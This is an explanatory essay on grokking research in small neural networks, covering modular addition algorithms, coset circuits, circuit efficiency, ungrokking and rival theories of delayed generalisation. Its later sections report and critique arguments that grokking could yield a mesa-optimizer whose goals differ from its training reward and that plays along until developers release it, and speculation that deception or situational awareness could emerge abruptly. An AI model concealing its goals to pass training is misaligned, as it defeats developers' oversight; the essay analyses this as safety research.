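$$\text{Pizza score} = \left|\cos\!\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

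In the example with seven numbers, the pairs (4, 4), (3, 5) and (2, 6) all add up to 1. The Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 in each case. The Pizza gives it 1, 0.623 and 0.223. The last score is low because 2 and 6 are almost opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is close to the centre, where all the slices meet.

The network with fixed attention had this weakness. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one of its circles, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its scores and the Clock formula only 75%. The network got 33% of its answers right with one circle and 91% with three, because different circles fail on different pairs.

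The researchers also varied how much of the normal attention a network could use. As this amount increased, the algorithm most networks learned changed fairly sharply from the Pizza to the Clock. In wider networks, the change came at a higher level of attention. Some networks seemed to use both algorithms at once.

Only 34% of the paper's one-layer transformers placed numbers on clean circles. The paper used a strict cutoff for "circular", but in other networks the numbers formed lines or more complicated curves, and it leaves most of these unexplained.

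These results are consistent with Nanda's account of his own network, which had ordinary attention, and Zhong and colleagues found the Clock in similar networks. But they weaken some of the evidence for that account. Both algorithms start with the same circles, so finding periodic embeddings doesn't show which one a network uses. The Clock formula's 75% fit to a network that wasn't using the Clock also shows that the wrong mechanism can fit the outputs fairly well.

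### Shuffles instead of sums

A bigger dispute was over whether the algorithm extends to other tasks. Modular addition is a group, which is roughly a set of things that one can combine and undo. The 120 ways to shuffle five cards form another group, called $S_5$. Combining two shuffles means doing one after the other, and the order matters, unlike in addition.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks use one algorithm for all groups. Mathematicians can represent each element $g$ of a group by a matrix $\rho(g)$, chosen so that multiplying matrices matches combining elements:

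$$\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab).$$

In their account, the network looks up the matrices for $a$ and $b$, multiplies them, and scores each answer $c$ by

$$\text{score}(c) = \text{tr}\big(\rho(a)\rho(b)\rho(c^{-1})\big),$$

where $c^{-1}$ undoes $c$ and "tr" adds up the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. This is highest when $c = ab$. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and the score comes to $2\cos(w(a+b-c))$. Nanda's algorithm is then a special case, which is an impressive unification.

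The results for $S_5$ seemed to support the theory. Two of the patterns it allows explained 84.8% of the variance in one network's scores, and using only those two patterns cut its test loss by 70%. Networks from different training runs used different matrices, so Chughtai and colleagues concluded that networks share a general method but not the details.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with the same setup but concluded instead that neurons sort shuffles into cosets, which are equal-sized sets built from a smaller group inside the larger one. For example, the shuffles that move the card in place 1 to place 5 form a coset of 24 shuffles.

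Suppose a neuron helps determine whether two shuffles together move a card from place 1 to place 5. The first shuffle moves the card to some place $m$, so the second must move whatever is in place $m$ to place 5. The network gives the five possible places the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 for one shuffle, and the opposite values for the other. The two values add to zero exactly when the places match. With 25 such tests, one for each pair of starting and final places, the network can identify the combined shuffle without multiplying any matrices.

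If this is right, some changes to the network should be harmless and others disastrous. Stander and colleagues tried several, on 128 networks:

| Change | Mean accuracy | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | $2.0 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Reverse the sign of both shuffles' values | 100% | $2.0 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Reverse the sign of one shuffle's values | 0% | 22 |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100% | $3.7 \times 10^{-13}$ |

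The most striking result is the last one, that networks trained with ReLU improved when the researchers replaced it with absolute value. ReLU turns every negative total into zero, so a single neuron can't distinguish a match from half of the mismatches. Absolute value removes this problem. The matrix account gives no reason to expect the improvement.

Stander and colleagues also proved that counting shared cosets produces scores that correlate with the patterns Chughtai and colleagues had found, so those correlations fit both accounts. The earlier results of deleting parts of the network fit both accounts too. Only direct evidence of matrix multiplication would favour the matrix account, and they found none, apart from a trivial case in which the "matrix" is +1 or −1.

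The coset account is therefore better supported for these networks. The dispute seems to have been friendly, since the acknowledgements thank Bilal Chughtai for helpful discussions and Nanda for telling the researchers to "not hold back for fear of offending" him. The original grokking paper already contained a clue, as Power and colleagues had included a plot for $S_5$ in which the shuffles form clusters and noted in the caption that each cluster is a coset.

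### One algorithm behind the variants?

Cosets don't obviously help with addition modulo 113, because a group with a prime number of elements contains no smaller groups except the trivial one, and so has no useful cosets. By the end of 2023, researchers had described the Clock, the Pizza and coset circuits but had no common explanation for them.

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) proposed an algorithm based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets you identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer to a coset, and the cosets have only one number in common.

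With a prime modulus, the network can only use "approximate cosets", which are sets of numbers that lie close together on one of its circles. At frequency 14, a number's nearest neighbours modulo 113 are the numbers 8 away from it, then those 16 away, and so on. A neuron with this frequency is active when the answer falls within one stretch of the circle. Several answers fall within that stretch, but neurons with other frequencies are active for different sets of numbers, and only the right answer is in all of them. On this view, the sums of cosines that Nanda found are an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, and the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of implementing it.

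The proposal makes a prediction about how many frequencies a network needs. If a network picks $m$ frequencies at random and

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2 - 2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1},$$

then with probability at least $\rho$ the right answer beats every wrong one by more than a fraction $\delta$ of its own score. Here $n$ is the modulus. For $n = 113$, four frequencies are enough for an even chance of a 10% margin, and six for a 90% chance. Squaring the modulus, to 12,769, raises the first figure only to eight. McCracken and colleagues trained networks on a wide range of moduli, both prime and composite, and the number of frequencies did grow with the logarithm of the modulus.

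The researchers also replaced the neurons' activity with ideal waves in networks of one to four layers, and accuracy stayed at 100% in many setups. In the later layers of transformers, they had to add terms in $a+b$ to the simple waves in $a$ and $b$. When the modulus was 66, which has exact cosets, networks tended to learn the frequencies that match those cosets.

This unifies results that had looked unrelated and predicts a quantity that nobody had explained, but it does so partly by leaving out differences between algorithms. The Clock and the Pizza still make errors on different inputs, and predicting those errors requires knowing which one a network uses. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) has a similar trade-off. It treats a pair of angles as a point on a torus, the surface of a doughnut, and modular addition as a map from the torus to a circle. Any network that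 represents its inputs on circles and adds correctly has to compute something equivalent to this map, so most of the information about a particular network is in how it does so.

McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks use cosets or approximate cosets for every group, but they have only considered the two extremes, modular addition and permutations. They also found that a network with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding learns every available frequency (their number is about half the modulus). Adding either a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer reduces the number learned to a handful. Their theorem shows that a handful is enough, but they can't explain why training finds that solution only when the network has one of these additions.

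## Does that algorithm explain why grokking happens?

The addition algorithm explains what the network computes once it has generalised, but not why it takes so long to generalise. Adding angles doesn't require a delay. When a network trains on much more of the addition table, its training loss and test loss drop together. An explanation of grokking has to cover why a network with less data first memorises its examples, then replaces a solution that already gets all of them right.

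### A phase change with limited data

In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda and Lieberum proposed that a network groks when a task that it learns in a phase change is combined with limited training data and regularisation such as weight decay.

They trained small transformers on several tasks, including five-digit addition, predicting the repeat of a random sequence, and picking out the one large number in a list. With plenty of data, the loss on each task dropped quickly at some point in training. When they limited the data and added weight decay, they produced grokking on every task.

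Five-digit addition is the most useful case because the network trained on only 700 of the ten billion possible pairs of numbers. In the original grokking experiments, the training set was a large share of a small table, so the network might have been filling in gaps between examples it had seen. That is much harder to believe for five-digit addition.

Nanda found the figure of 700 by trial and error. With too few examples the network only memorised, and with plenty it generalised without a delay. Grokking appeared just above the crossover between memorising and generalising. He had reason to expect a crossover because memorising gets more complex with every extra example, while a general rule stays equally complex however many examples it covers.

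His explanation for the sudden drop is that a general solution has several parts that only help when they work together. Suppose that a circuit's strength is the product of two parts, $s = uv$. Gradient descent then changes $u$ in proportion to

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u} = v\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial s}.$$

If $v$ is 0.01, the push on $u$ is a hundredth of what it would be if $v$ were 1. Each part grows slowly while the other is weak, and then both speed up. Nanda assumed that memorising doesn't need this kind of coordination, so the network memorises first.

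After the network has memorised its examples, the pressure to lower the loss and the pressure to shrink the weights nearly balance. But any change that lets the network fit the same examples with smaller weights still helps. For instance, a network that uses the fact that $x + y = y + x$ needs to memorise only half as many sums. Nanda thought the network moves gradually towards the general solution in this way, and removes the memorised one once the general one is good enough.

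The progress measures fit this account, since they show the addition algorithm growing for thousands of epochs before test performance improves. Training loss also dropped noticeably after the network grokked, as expected if the new solution is simpler. Nanda's favourite evidence came from Eric Michaud, another grokking researcher. Michaud took the directions along which the trained network arranges numbers in a circle, and looked at the untrained network along the same directions. The numbers already formed a rough circle, which suggests that training strengthens a structure that was already there by chance.

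The phase change account gives a recipe for producing grokking on new tasks, so it does more than rename the phenomenon, but it is weaker as an explanation of the delay. All of the tasks had phase changes, so they can't show that grokking needs one, and Nanda labelled the part about coordination as speculation. He said he had reduced his confusion about grokking to his confusion about phase changes.

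### Was it the optimizer?

Nanda and Lieberum trained their networks with AdamW, an optimizer that divides each weight's gradient by its typical recent size. A commenter under the post argued that this rescaling causes phase changes, and that plain gradient descent wouldn't produce them.

The argument used a model with 100 training examples and 101 weights. Each example $i$ has its own weight, $w_i$, and all the examples share another weight, $b$. The prediction for example $i$ is $w_i + b$, and the right answer is always 1. The model can memorise by setting every $w_i$ to 1 and $b$ to 0, or generalise by setting every $w_i$ to 0 and $b$ to 1. The weight norm is 10 for the memorised solution and 1 for the general one.

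Starting from zero, plain gradient descent moves $b$ a hundred times as fast as any $w_i$, because all 100 examples contribute to the gradient of $b$ and only one contributes to the gradient of each $w_i$. It ends with $b = 100/101$ and each $w_i = 1/101$. AdamW moves all 101 weights at the same speed, so each reaches 0.5. A new example has no weight of its own, so the model's prediction for it is just $b$, which is about 0.99 after plain gradient descent and 0.5 after AdamW. The commenter expected weight decay to pull AdamW's solution towards the general one later in training, and thought this shift was the phase change.

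In January 2023 the commenter added a note withdrawing the argument. The argument had assumed that the loss would counteract weight decay more for $b$ than for the other weights, because $b$ has the larger gradient. But AdamW rescales that gradient as well, so the effect is the same for all 101 weights and they stay equal. When the commenter ran the model with small random batches of examples, AdamW did make the memorising weights smaller, but they were smaller from the start of training, and the model never grokked.

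The retraction left open whether grokking needs AdamW, and later experiments show that it doesn't. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) trained four-layer networks without attention on addition modulo 97, using gradient descent with momentum, and compared them with transformers trained with AdamW. All ten runs grokked, with an average delay of 45,600 steps without AdamW and 50,800 with it.

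In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) tried a much wider range of learning rules on addition modulo 31. Networks grokked with Adam and with all eight optimizers that replaced it. With four other rules, networks fitted the training set, but their accuracy on unseen pairs stayed near zero for 15,000 epochs. One of these four rules keeps only the sign of each gradient, and the other three replace the true gradient or add something to it.

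Sager and colleagues think that weight decay explains the difference. After a network has fitted its training data, weight decay can remove weight from directions that don't affect the training outputs, but a learning signal that isn't a true gradient can keep weight there. The norm of this leftover weight averaged between 5.3 and 8.5 for the rules that grokked and stayed between 26 and 135 for the others. The norm didn't predict which runs would grok under the same rule, so it is probably only part of the explanation. But the optimizer seems to matter mostly through its effect on what weight decay can remove.

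### Circuit efficiency

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) gave the most complete explanation of why weight decay would favour a general solution. (This is the Rohin Shah who objected to the forum post about Matt Botvinick's work.) The paper starts from the total that training minimises, the loss plus the weight decay penalty.

The cross-entropy loss used here depends on the network's confidence as well as its correctness. Even when every training answer is right, giving the right answers higher scores lowers the loss further. Higher scores usually need larger weights, which weight decay penalises.

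A circuit is efficient if it produces high scores with small weights. If a network contains a memorising circuit and a general circuit that each get all the training examples right, training can lower the total loss by strengthening the more efficient circuit and weakening the other.

Grokking follows from three conditions: only the general circuit works on new examples, it is more efficient than the memorising circuit, and the network learns it more slowly. Varma and colleagues checked that these are enough by simulating two fixed lookup tables, one for each circuit, with adjustable strengths. With all three conditions, the simulation grokked. When they made the general table less efficient, test loss never fell. When the two tables were equally quick to learn, test loss fell immediately.

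These conditions resemble those of Davies and colleagues, who had to assume that the general pattern eventually prevails. Varma and colleagues replaced that assumption with a measurable quantity. They still assumed the difference in speed and listed its cause as an open question. Nanda's idea about coordinating parts is one possible cause.

They also developed Nanda's point about the crossover to explain why the circuits differ in efficiency. A general circuit doesn't have to change when the training set grows, but a memorising circuit has to store each new example. In the commenter's model with 101 weights, memorising $D$ examples takes a weight norm of $\sqrt{D}$, while the general solution takes a norm of 1 for any number of examples. A real general circuit needs a larger norm than that. If it needed a norm of 30, memorising would take a smaller norm below 900 examples, and the general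 circuit would take a smaller norm above that. Varma and colleagues call the crossover the critical dataset size, $D_{\text{crit}}$.

To test this, they needed networks that contained only one kind of circuit. They trained some networks on random labels, which can only be memorised. They trained others on large parts of the table for addition modulo 113, and kept those in which more than 95% of the output came from the waves that the addition algorithm uses. For a given score, the memorising networks needed larger weights as the dataset grew, but the general ones didn't. The results varied a lot with the random starting point, and the best memorising networks were more efficient than the general ones.

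Efficiency in this sense depends little on how many neurons a circuit uses. Sager and colleagues changed Adam's input so that every neuron in a layer received an equally strong learning signal. The effective number of neurons in the addition circuit rose from about 154 to 254 out of 256, while the network's training loss and weight norm stayed within a few percent of their earlier values.

### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

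If the critical dataset size is real, a network that has grokked should go back to memorising when its training set becomes small enough. Varma and colleagues predicted this and called it ungrokking. They trained networks on the full addition table until they made no errors, then continued training on only part of it. When that part was below a certain size, accuracy on the rest of the table fell from almost perfect to almost zero. The same thing happened on many other tasks.

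The theory also predicts that the strength of weight decay won't affect where this happens. The critical size depends on which circuit is more efficient, and stronger weight decay doesn't change that. When the researchers plotted final accuracy against dataset size for several strengths, the curves almost coincided. (The prediction concerns where a network ends up. Weight decay still affects how long grokking takes, and Manir and Rupa think that it stopped some of their networks from grokking at all by preventing them from memorising.)

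Semi-grokking might happen near the critical size, where the two circuits are about equally efficient. The network could settle on a mixture of both and reach only middling test accuracy after a delay. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 of the 12,769 pairs. At least six clearly semi-grokked, and an example run ended at 83%. Many others hovered at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before they generalised fully.

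Ungrokking is the best example in the grokking literature of an explanation that passes the prediction test. As far as Varma and colleagues knew, nobody had reported it before. The theory implied that it would happen, that the change would be sharp, and that the strength of weight decay would make no difference, and each of these predictions could easily have been false. Semi-grokking is weaker evidence because, as the researchers say, the theory also allowed for one circuit to dominate completely.

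In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a reader asked whether rival theories could have predicted the same results, since results support a theory only if they are more likely under it than under its rivals. A co-author replied that most of the rivals have no implications either way. That makes the likelihood ratio hard to estimate, but it is probably well above 1 for ungrokking. Researchers already knew that networks forget old tasks when they train on new ones, so someone without the theory might have expected some forgetting. But they would have had little reason to expect a sharp threshold in the same place for every strength of weight decay.

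The theory has been less successful at predicting exact quantities. Varma and colleagues assumed in their simulation that a circuit's scores and its weight norm follow a power law. The author who replied to the reader said that nearly all of their evidence seemed to contradict this assumption, and that their other attempts at quantitative predictions had also failed.

The most serious gap is that some networks grok without weight decay, including the best-known run in the original paper by Power and colleagues. Varma and colleagues accept that this makes their explanation incomplete. They suggest that gradient descent is mildly biased toward efficient circuits even without weight decay, which would explain why grokking usually takes longer in that case. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

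### Rival explanations of the delay

The academic theories of grokking mostly differ over what delays generalisation. In 2022 Ziming Liu and colleagues proposed an "effective theory" of representation learning, in which a network generalises once it has arranged its inputs in the right structure. For a simple addition task, they showed that this happens when there is enough data to determine the structure. This explains why networks need a minimum amount of data to generalise. As Varma and colleagues point out, the theory doesn't explain semi-grokking. It also seems to imply that ungrokking shouldn't happen, because a network that has grokked already has the right structure.

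Liu, Michaud and Max Tegmark then argued in *Omnigrok* (2023) that the delay comes from the size of the initial weights. A network that starts with very large weights can fit its training data quickly but generalises only after weight decay has slowly shrunk them to a suitable size. They used large initial weights to produce grokking in image classification, where it doesn't normally occur. But the size of the initial weights can't explain why a network that has already generalised goes back to memorising when its training set shrinks.

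*Omnigrok* may be compatible with circuit efficiency. Varma and colleagues think that image tasks already have efficient general circuits, and that large initial weights add the missing condition, slow learning. Nobody in the LessWrong discussion could fully explain why large weights would slow the general circuit more than the memorising one. One suggestion was that large weights slow both circuits, and that the gap in timing is usually too brief to notice.

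Tanishq Kumar and colleagues (2023) described grokking as a transition from "lazy" to "rich" training. In the lazy phase, the network fits its training data while barely changing the features it started with. In the rich phase, it learns new features that suit the task. This can explain grokking without weight decay, which is the main gap in the efficiency theory, because the features can change late for other reasons. It can't explain every kind of late generalisation. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, mention research in which models generalise late even though their features are fixed. (The first author is Akash Kumar, a different researcher.)

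The most recent of these theories concerns the limits of computer arithmetic. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025), Lucas Prieto and colleagues argue that a network without weight decay keeps lowering its loss by scaling up its scores, which doesn't change any of its answers. This delays generalisation, and eventually the scores get so large that rounding errors stop the network from learning. The theory explains why many networks without weight decay never generalise, and why some of them do when researchers prevent the rounding errors. It doesn't explain ungrokking, which Varma and colleagues produced by removing training examples while using weight decay.

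Nanda and Lieberum had run into a similar problem in 2022. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, the smallest loss above zero that their program could calculate for an example was about $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$. Once the network was confident enough, some losses rounded to zero, those examples stopped contributing to training, and the loss then spiked. They fixed this by calculating the loss more precisely, and mentioned the problem only as a side observation.

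*The Slingshot Mechanism* (2022), by Thilak and colleagues, attributes grokking to instability in training. They found that very late in training, optimizers like Adam can alternate between stable and unstable periods, visible as cycles in the size of the last layer's weights. This might explain grokking without weight decay. But in experiments by Varma and colleagues, most networks grokked without any such cycles.

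Of these theories, the efficiency theory has the best record of predictions, but only for networks with weight decay. The delay may have different causes in different experiments, including large initial weights, slow feature learning and rounding errors.

### What the 2026 experiments changed

Experiments from 2026 give a more detailed picture of what happens during the delay, and some of the earlier descriptions now look too simple.

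**Which frequencies win.** In February, He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explained how each neuron ends up with a single frequency. An untrained neuron's weights contain a random mixture of all the frequencies. Each one has an input phase $\phi$ and an output phase $\psi$, which say where its wave starts in the weights going into the neuron and in those coming out. In a trained neuron, the output phase is twice the input phase, so the researchers measured the misalignment

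$$D = 2\phi - \psi \pmod{2\pi}.$$

A frequency grows faster the closer $D$ is to zero and the stronger it already is. Small initial differences therefore grow, and the frequency that starts with the best combination of strength and alignment comes to dominate the neuron. He et al. proved this for a simplified network with small initial weights and saw the same pattern in experiments.

This supports Nanda's guess, based partly on Michaud's rough circle, that training strengthens structure already there by luck. It also partly answers how the random starting point determines which circuit a network learns, a question Varma and colleagues had left open. It doesn't by itself explain the delay, because the same competition occurs when the network trains on the whole table and has nothing left to generalise to.

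To study the delay, He and colleagues trained a network with weight decay on 75% of the table for addition modulo 23. While the network memorised, all the frequencies in each neuron grew at different rates. This produced a distorted version of the addition algorithm that fitted only the training data and unseen pairs whose mirror image was in the training data, since the network gives the same output for $3 + 5$ and $5 + 3$. Weight decay then removed the weaker frequencies, and test loss fell sharply.

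The total size of the weights was still growing at that point, which is a problem for any simple explanation in which a network generalises because its weights shrink. Nanda and colleagues saw the weights shrink in their own network while the addition circuit formed, but shrinking evidently isn't necessary for generalisation.

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (Swaroop, March 2026) looked for the algorithm at the moment when a network first fits its training data. The networks had one hidden layer and trained on 30% of the table for addition modulo 97. When they first reached 99% accuracy on the training pairs, they got none of the other pairs right.

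Swaroop then took the strongest frequency and the phases from each neuron and built a new network with perfectly regular waves in place of the learned weights. Without further training, it got an average of 85% of the unseen pairs right over 15 runs. The same procedure applied to random weights scored about 1%, which is chance, so the accuracy didn't come from the procedure itself.

Networks trained with 30% of their labels wrong never generalised, and got only 0.4% of unseen pairs right at the end of training. Cleaned-up versions of these networks got 95.8% right. Swaroop concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already there.

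This agrees with the progress measures but puts the start of circuit formation earlier. In Swaroop's networks, the circuit's main ingredients were in place by the end of memorisation. If that holds more widely, the "slow" general circuit in the efficiency theory appears early but is slow to become strong and clean.

"Already there" is a little too strong, because Swaroop's procedure makes all the waves equally large and removes everything else, which is a good part of what the network still has to learn. When Swaroop kept the learned wave sizes and biases, accuracy at the same point in training was only 37% to 63%, depending on how many labels were wrong. The procedure also failed almost completely on networks with tanh neurons, a common type. All these experiments used modular addition and one small architecture.

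In October, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan showed that a network can learn to generalise while its training loss is flat. Grokking is usually described as including a long stretch like this, in which nothing seems to happen. Because cross-entropy depends on confidence as well as correctness, it can level off well above zero while the features keep changing.

They trained 20 networks on addition modulo 31 and watched steps 4,500 to 12,000, a window they had chosen before the runs. Every network got all its training examples right throughout, and the training loss varied by less than 8%. Accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to between 92% and 98%.

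At regular intervals, the researchers also fitted a new final layer to the network's features, using only the training data, and tested it separately. The new layer passed 90% on unseen pairs at step 6,500 in every run, while the networks' own final layers passed 90% between steps 9,631 and 11,665. So for part of the delay, the features were already good enough, but the final layer hadn't yet learned to use them.

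This supports the claim by Nanda and colleagues that a flat curve can hide steady progress. It also weakens one piece of Nanda's earlier evidence, the drop in training loss after grokking. In one set of transformers that Kumar and Sankaranarayanan trained, training loss rose during generalisation. That doesn't contradict the efficiency theory, in which smaller weights can offset a higher cross-entropy.

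However, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan used an unusual optimizer that takes steps of a fixed length however small the gradient is, so the weights can keep moving when the loss is flat. They also tried replacing its updates to the hidden layers with ordinary gradients rescaled to a fixed length. Deeper networks still generalised, but their training loss kept falling while they generalised.

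## Does grokking bear on sudden capabilities or hidden goals in AI systems?

Grokking is some evidence that a network can gain an ability abruptly, but it gives little reason to expect AI systems to develop goals of their own. The LessWrong user orthonormal drew a much stronger conclusion. In a 2022 comment under Nanda and Lieberum's post, orthonormal called their work some of the most significant alignment work of recent years, and later explained why in *Mesa-Optimizers via Grokking*. Orthonormal argued that the process that replaces memorised sums with an addition algorithm could also produce a mesa-optimizer, a system inside the network that searches for ways to meet an objective no programmer chose.

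### From an addition circuit to an optimizer

The argument has roughly six steps. The notes in brackets give the support for each.

1. A general circuit is simpler than a store of memorised answers, so training that penalises complexity eventually favours it. (Grokking experiments support this for small networks with weight decay and enough data.)
2. Training then switches to the general circuit suddenly. (The experiments partly support this. Test accuracy can jump, but the circuit behind it grows for thousands of epochs.)
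3. Larger models and datasets produce stronger and faster grokking, and a large model may be grokking many things at once. (This extrapolates from double descent and induction heads.)
4. An optimizer, which notices regularities in its environment and makes plans, is a general circuit of this kind. (This is an analogy.)
5. Training selects the optimizer only for matching the best behaviour in training, so its goals could differ from the reward. (This comes from the theory of mesa-optimization, and grokking supports it only indirectly.)
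6. The first optimizer could far outperform whatever it replaces. It would then have capacity to spare for working out how training selects it, and could play along until the developers release the system. (This rests on an analogy with human evolution.)

The move from general circuits to optimizers carries most of the weight. orthonormal imagines an agent that has memorised a complicated policy, or rule for choosing actions. An optimizer could take over in some set of situations $S$ whenever that makes the whole system simpler:

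$$C(\text{memorised policy on } S) > C(\text{optimizer}) + C(S),$$

where $C$ stands for complexity and $C(S)$ is the cost of specifying those situations. Suppose that memorising the best moves for 1,000 mazes takes 20,000 bits, a planner takes 5,000, and a rule for recognising these mazes takes 500. Handing the mazes to the planner saves 14,500 bits. A better planner would match the best policy in more situations and so gain more control.

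This comparison leaves out general circuits that don't plan. The rule "keep your left hand on the wall" solves many mazes and is far simpler than a planner. The same gap appears in orthonormal's own illustration, in which a network learns to predict the night sky first by memorising each star system, then with epicycles and finally with Kepler's laws. Kepler's laws are simple and general, but a circuit that applies them doesn't pursue a goal. Nanda's addition circuit doesn't search either, since it only evaluates a formula. The experiments therefore show general circuits beating memorisation, but they don't show optimizers beating other general circuits.

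The claim that larger models grok more is only partly right. Song and Ye found consistent grokking only above a certain network size, but extra data tends to remove the delay before generalisation. One commenter asked why double descent would happen if large models were grokking constantly, since many overlapping improvements should give a smooth curve. The commenter's own answer was close to the account by Davies and colleagues, but added that memorising comes in the middle because general patterns vary widely in difficulty, while memorised examples are all about equally hard.

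Grokking illustrates one problem with detecting hidden goals. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* points out that the memorising and general circuits have similar training loss, so the loss can't show which one the network is using. A deceptive system would likewise give the answers its developers expect from an aligned one. However, the two circuits differ in how well they work on new examples, and neither has a goal.

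orthonormal relies on human history to argue that the optimizer would have a large advantage. Hominids went from small tribes to a global civilisation very quickly once they could accumulate knowledge across generations. This is a single case, and it is unclear how well it carries over to a circuit inside a network. The argument is also in tension with its own first step, because a penalty strong enough to remove memorised answers should also discourage machinery for thinking about anything besides the task. orthonormal accepts that competition could leave an optimizer little room for such thinking, but thinks a large enough advantage would create some.

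### The reply about training conditions

Lawrence Chan, a co-author of the peer-reviewed paper on Nanda's network, replied in the comments that the grokking research doesn't provide a mechanism for any of this. Chan wrote that the setups that produce grokking are "materially different" from how developers train language models. He thought grokking hints at something more basic about learning, similar to Nanda's idea that general solutions need several parts to work together.

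Chan also mentioned that forum writers had told several versions of the story in which an optimizer is simpler than a memorised policy, almost all of them before Nanda's work on grokking. So the addition network was mainly a vivid example of one circuit replacing another, and it didn't test the older claims about optimizers and their goals.

The biggest difference in training conditions is that a grokking network trains on the same few thousand examples over and over. Nanda and Lieberum asked whether grokking is relevant to large models and answered "Probably not", because models such as GPT-3 rarely train on the same example twice and repeated data can seriously harm them.

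Nanda and Lieberum thought phase changes were more likely to carry over. If most circuits form abruptly, a model might abruptly become capable of deception or gain situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances, such as being in training. Developers who hoped to catch clumsy early attempts at deception might get no warning. They called this highly speculative, because such capabilities may depend on many circuits that form at different times, and so may develop gradually.

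### Why Quintin Pope changed his mind

In February 2022, six months before Nanda and Lieberum's post, Pope proposed in *Hypothesis* that gradient descent favors general circuits because they help with more of the training examples. Suppose a network can store the answers to two training examples in separate circuits or in one shared circuit. Both examples strengthen the shared circuit, but each separate circuit is strengthened by only one example and tends to decay while the network trains on others. Pope expected circuits to keep merging this way until one covered the whole task.

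He also suggested, as a lesson for alignment, that advanced systems might learn a habit of generalising, which he called "mesa-generalization" after mesa-optimization. This habit might help them extend human ethics sensibly to new cases or lead to behaviour that nobody could predict from the training data.

Rohin Shah preferred a different explanation, in which training wanders until it finds the general solution and the model then quickly becomes confident in it. Pope replied that the change in the best-known grokking plot takes about 770,000 steps, or three quarters of the run, and looks quick only because the axis is logarithmic.

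Shah suggested a test. If the network has already found the right solution and is held back only by tiny gradients, multiplying the learning rate by 100 once grokking starts should make it finish about 100 times sooner. Tom Lieberum tried this on modular addition, where a hundredfold increase ruined the network's accuracy but a tenfold increase cut the grokking stage from about 1,700 steps to 150. On permutations, no increase helped. On modular division, a fivefold increase worked very well when used from the start of training, but destroyed the network's progress when introduced after grokking had started. Shah then gave up the prediction. The results didn't confirm Pope's account, because Pope thought that a speed-up wouldn't favour either explanation.

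By his 2023 roundup of grokking research, Pope thought he had been "way too excited" and that grokking was probably a fairly unimportant artefact of optimisation. His main reason was that Ziming Liu and colleagues had removed the delay by choosing better hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate or the size of the initial weights. Pope concluded that grokking comes from moderately bad training setups, in which a network first memorises and weak regularisation eventually corrects the mistake. He saw little reason to expect the findings to transfer to very capable AI, whose developers will presumably use good setups.

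He repeated the point about the axis when he criticised the name "grokking" for suggesting sudden insight, though he accepted that the change can be quick with weight decay. He also objected that most grokking experiments compare the most complicated way of fitting the data with the simplest, whereas in realistic problems researchers want to know which of many possible generalisations a network will learn. This objection applies to orthonormal's comparison between a planner and a memorised policy.

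Pope's argument about hyperparameters is a strong reason not to treat the delay as a general feature of deep learning. It is a weaker argument against sudden capabilities, because some of Nanda and Lieberum's networks went through phase changes on unlimited data without memorising anything first. orthonormal had also thought that the most dangerous optimizer would form early, before any overfitting. Good hyperparameters wouldn't rule out such an optimizer, but grokking wouldn't be evidence for one either.

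### Nanda's own verdict

Nanda thanked orthonormal for the praise in 2022 but replied that he "wouldn't personally consider this among the significant alignment work". He acknowledged in the post itself that he had become absorbed in the puzzle while on holiday and had worked out its relevance to alignment afterwards.

In a later self-review, he said he was proud of the research, mainly because it proved that people can reverse-engineer an unexpected algorithm from a trained network. He also credited it with bringing people into mechanistic interpretability. But he thought readers were too interested in the addition algorithm and in grokking. His techniques were specific to modular addition, and even a one-layer language model is much harder to interpret.

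He described grokking as "fragile" because it needs just the right amount of data. He wrote that it offers some hints that individual circuits form suddenly, but that researchers need much more evidence from real models. He expected anything like "true reasoning" to involve many circuits, each with its own phase change, so a network probably wouldn't grok it all at once.

### Language models and more realistic tasks

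Experiments from 2025 and 2026 make sudden capabilities in language models more plausible. They give much less support to the rest of orthonormal's argument, because none of them showed an optimizer with its own goals, and several suggest that the word "grokking" is used for quite different processes.

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, studied ten checkpoints saved during the training of OLMoE, a seven-billion-parameter language model that saw most of its training text about once. They counted a piece of training text as memorised once the model's loss on it became low and stayed close to its final value. To measure generalisation, they lightly trained each checkpoint to follow instructions, then tested it on mathematics, code and two kinds of question answering.

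Li and colleagues found no single moment at which the model generalised in all areas. But when they matched groups of training texts with similar test questions, performance on the questions improved after the loss on the texts had levelled off, a pattern they call "local grokking". The delay was longer for texts the model learned later.

The evidence for a sudden change is fairly weak. The researchers grouped test questions by when the model began to answer them consistently, so some of the jump in each group's accuracy comes from the grouping. They also counted low loss on text as memorisation even when the model hadn't seen that text yet, which they acknowledge earlier studies might have called generalisation.

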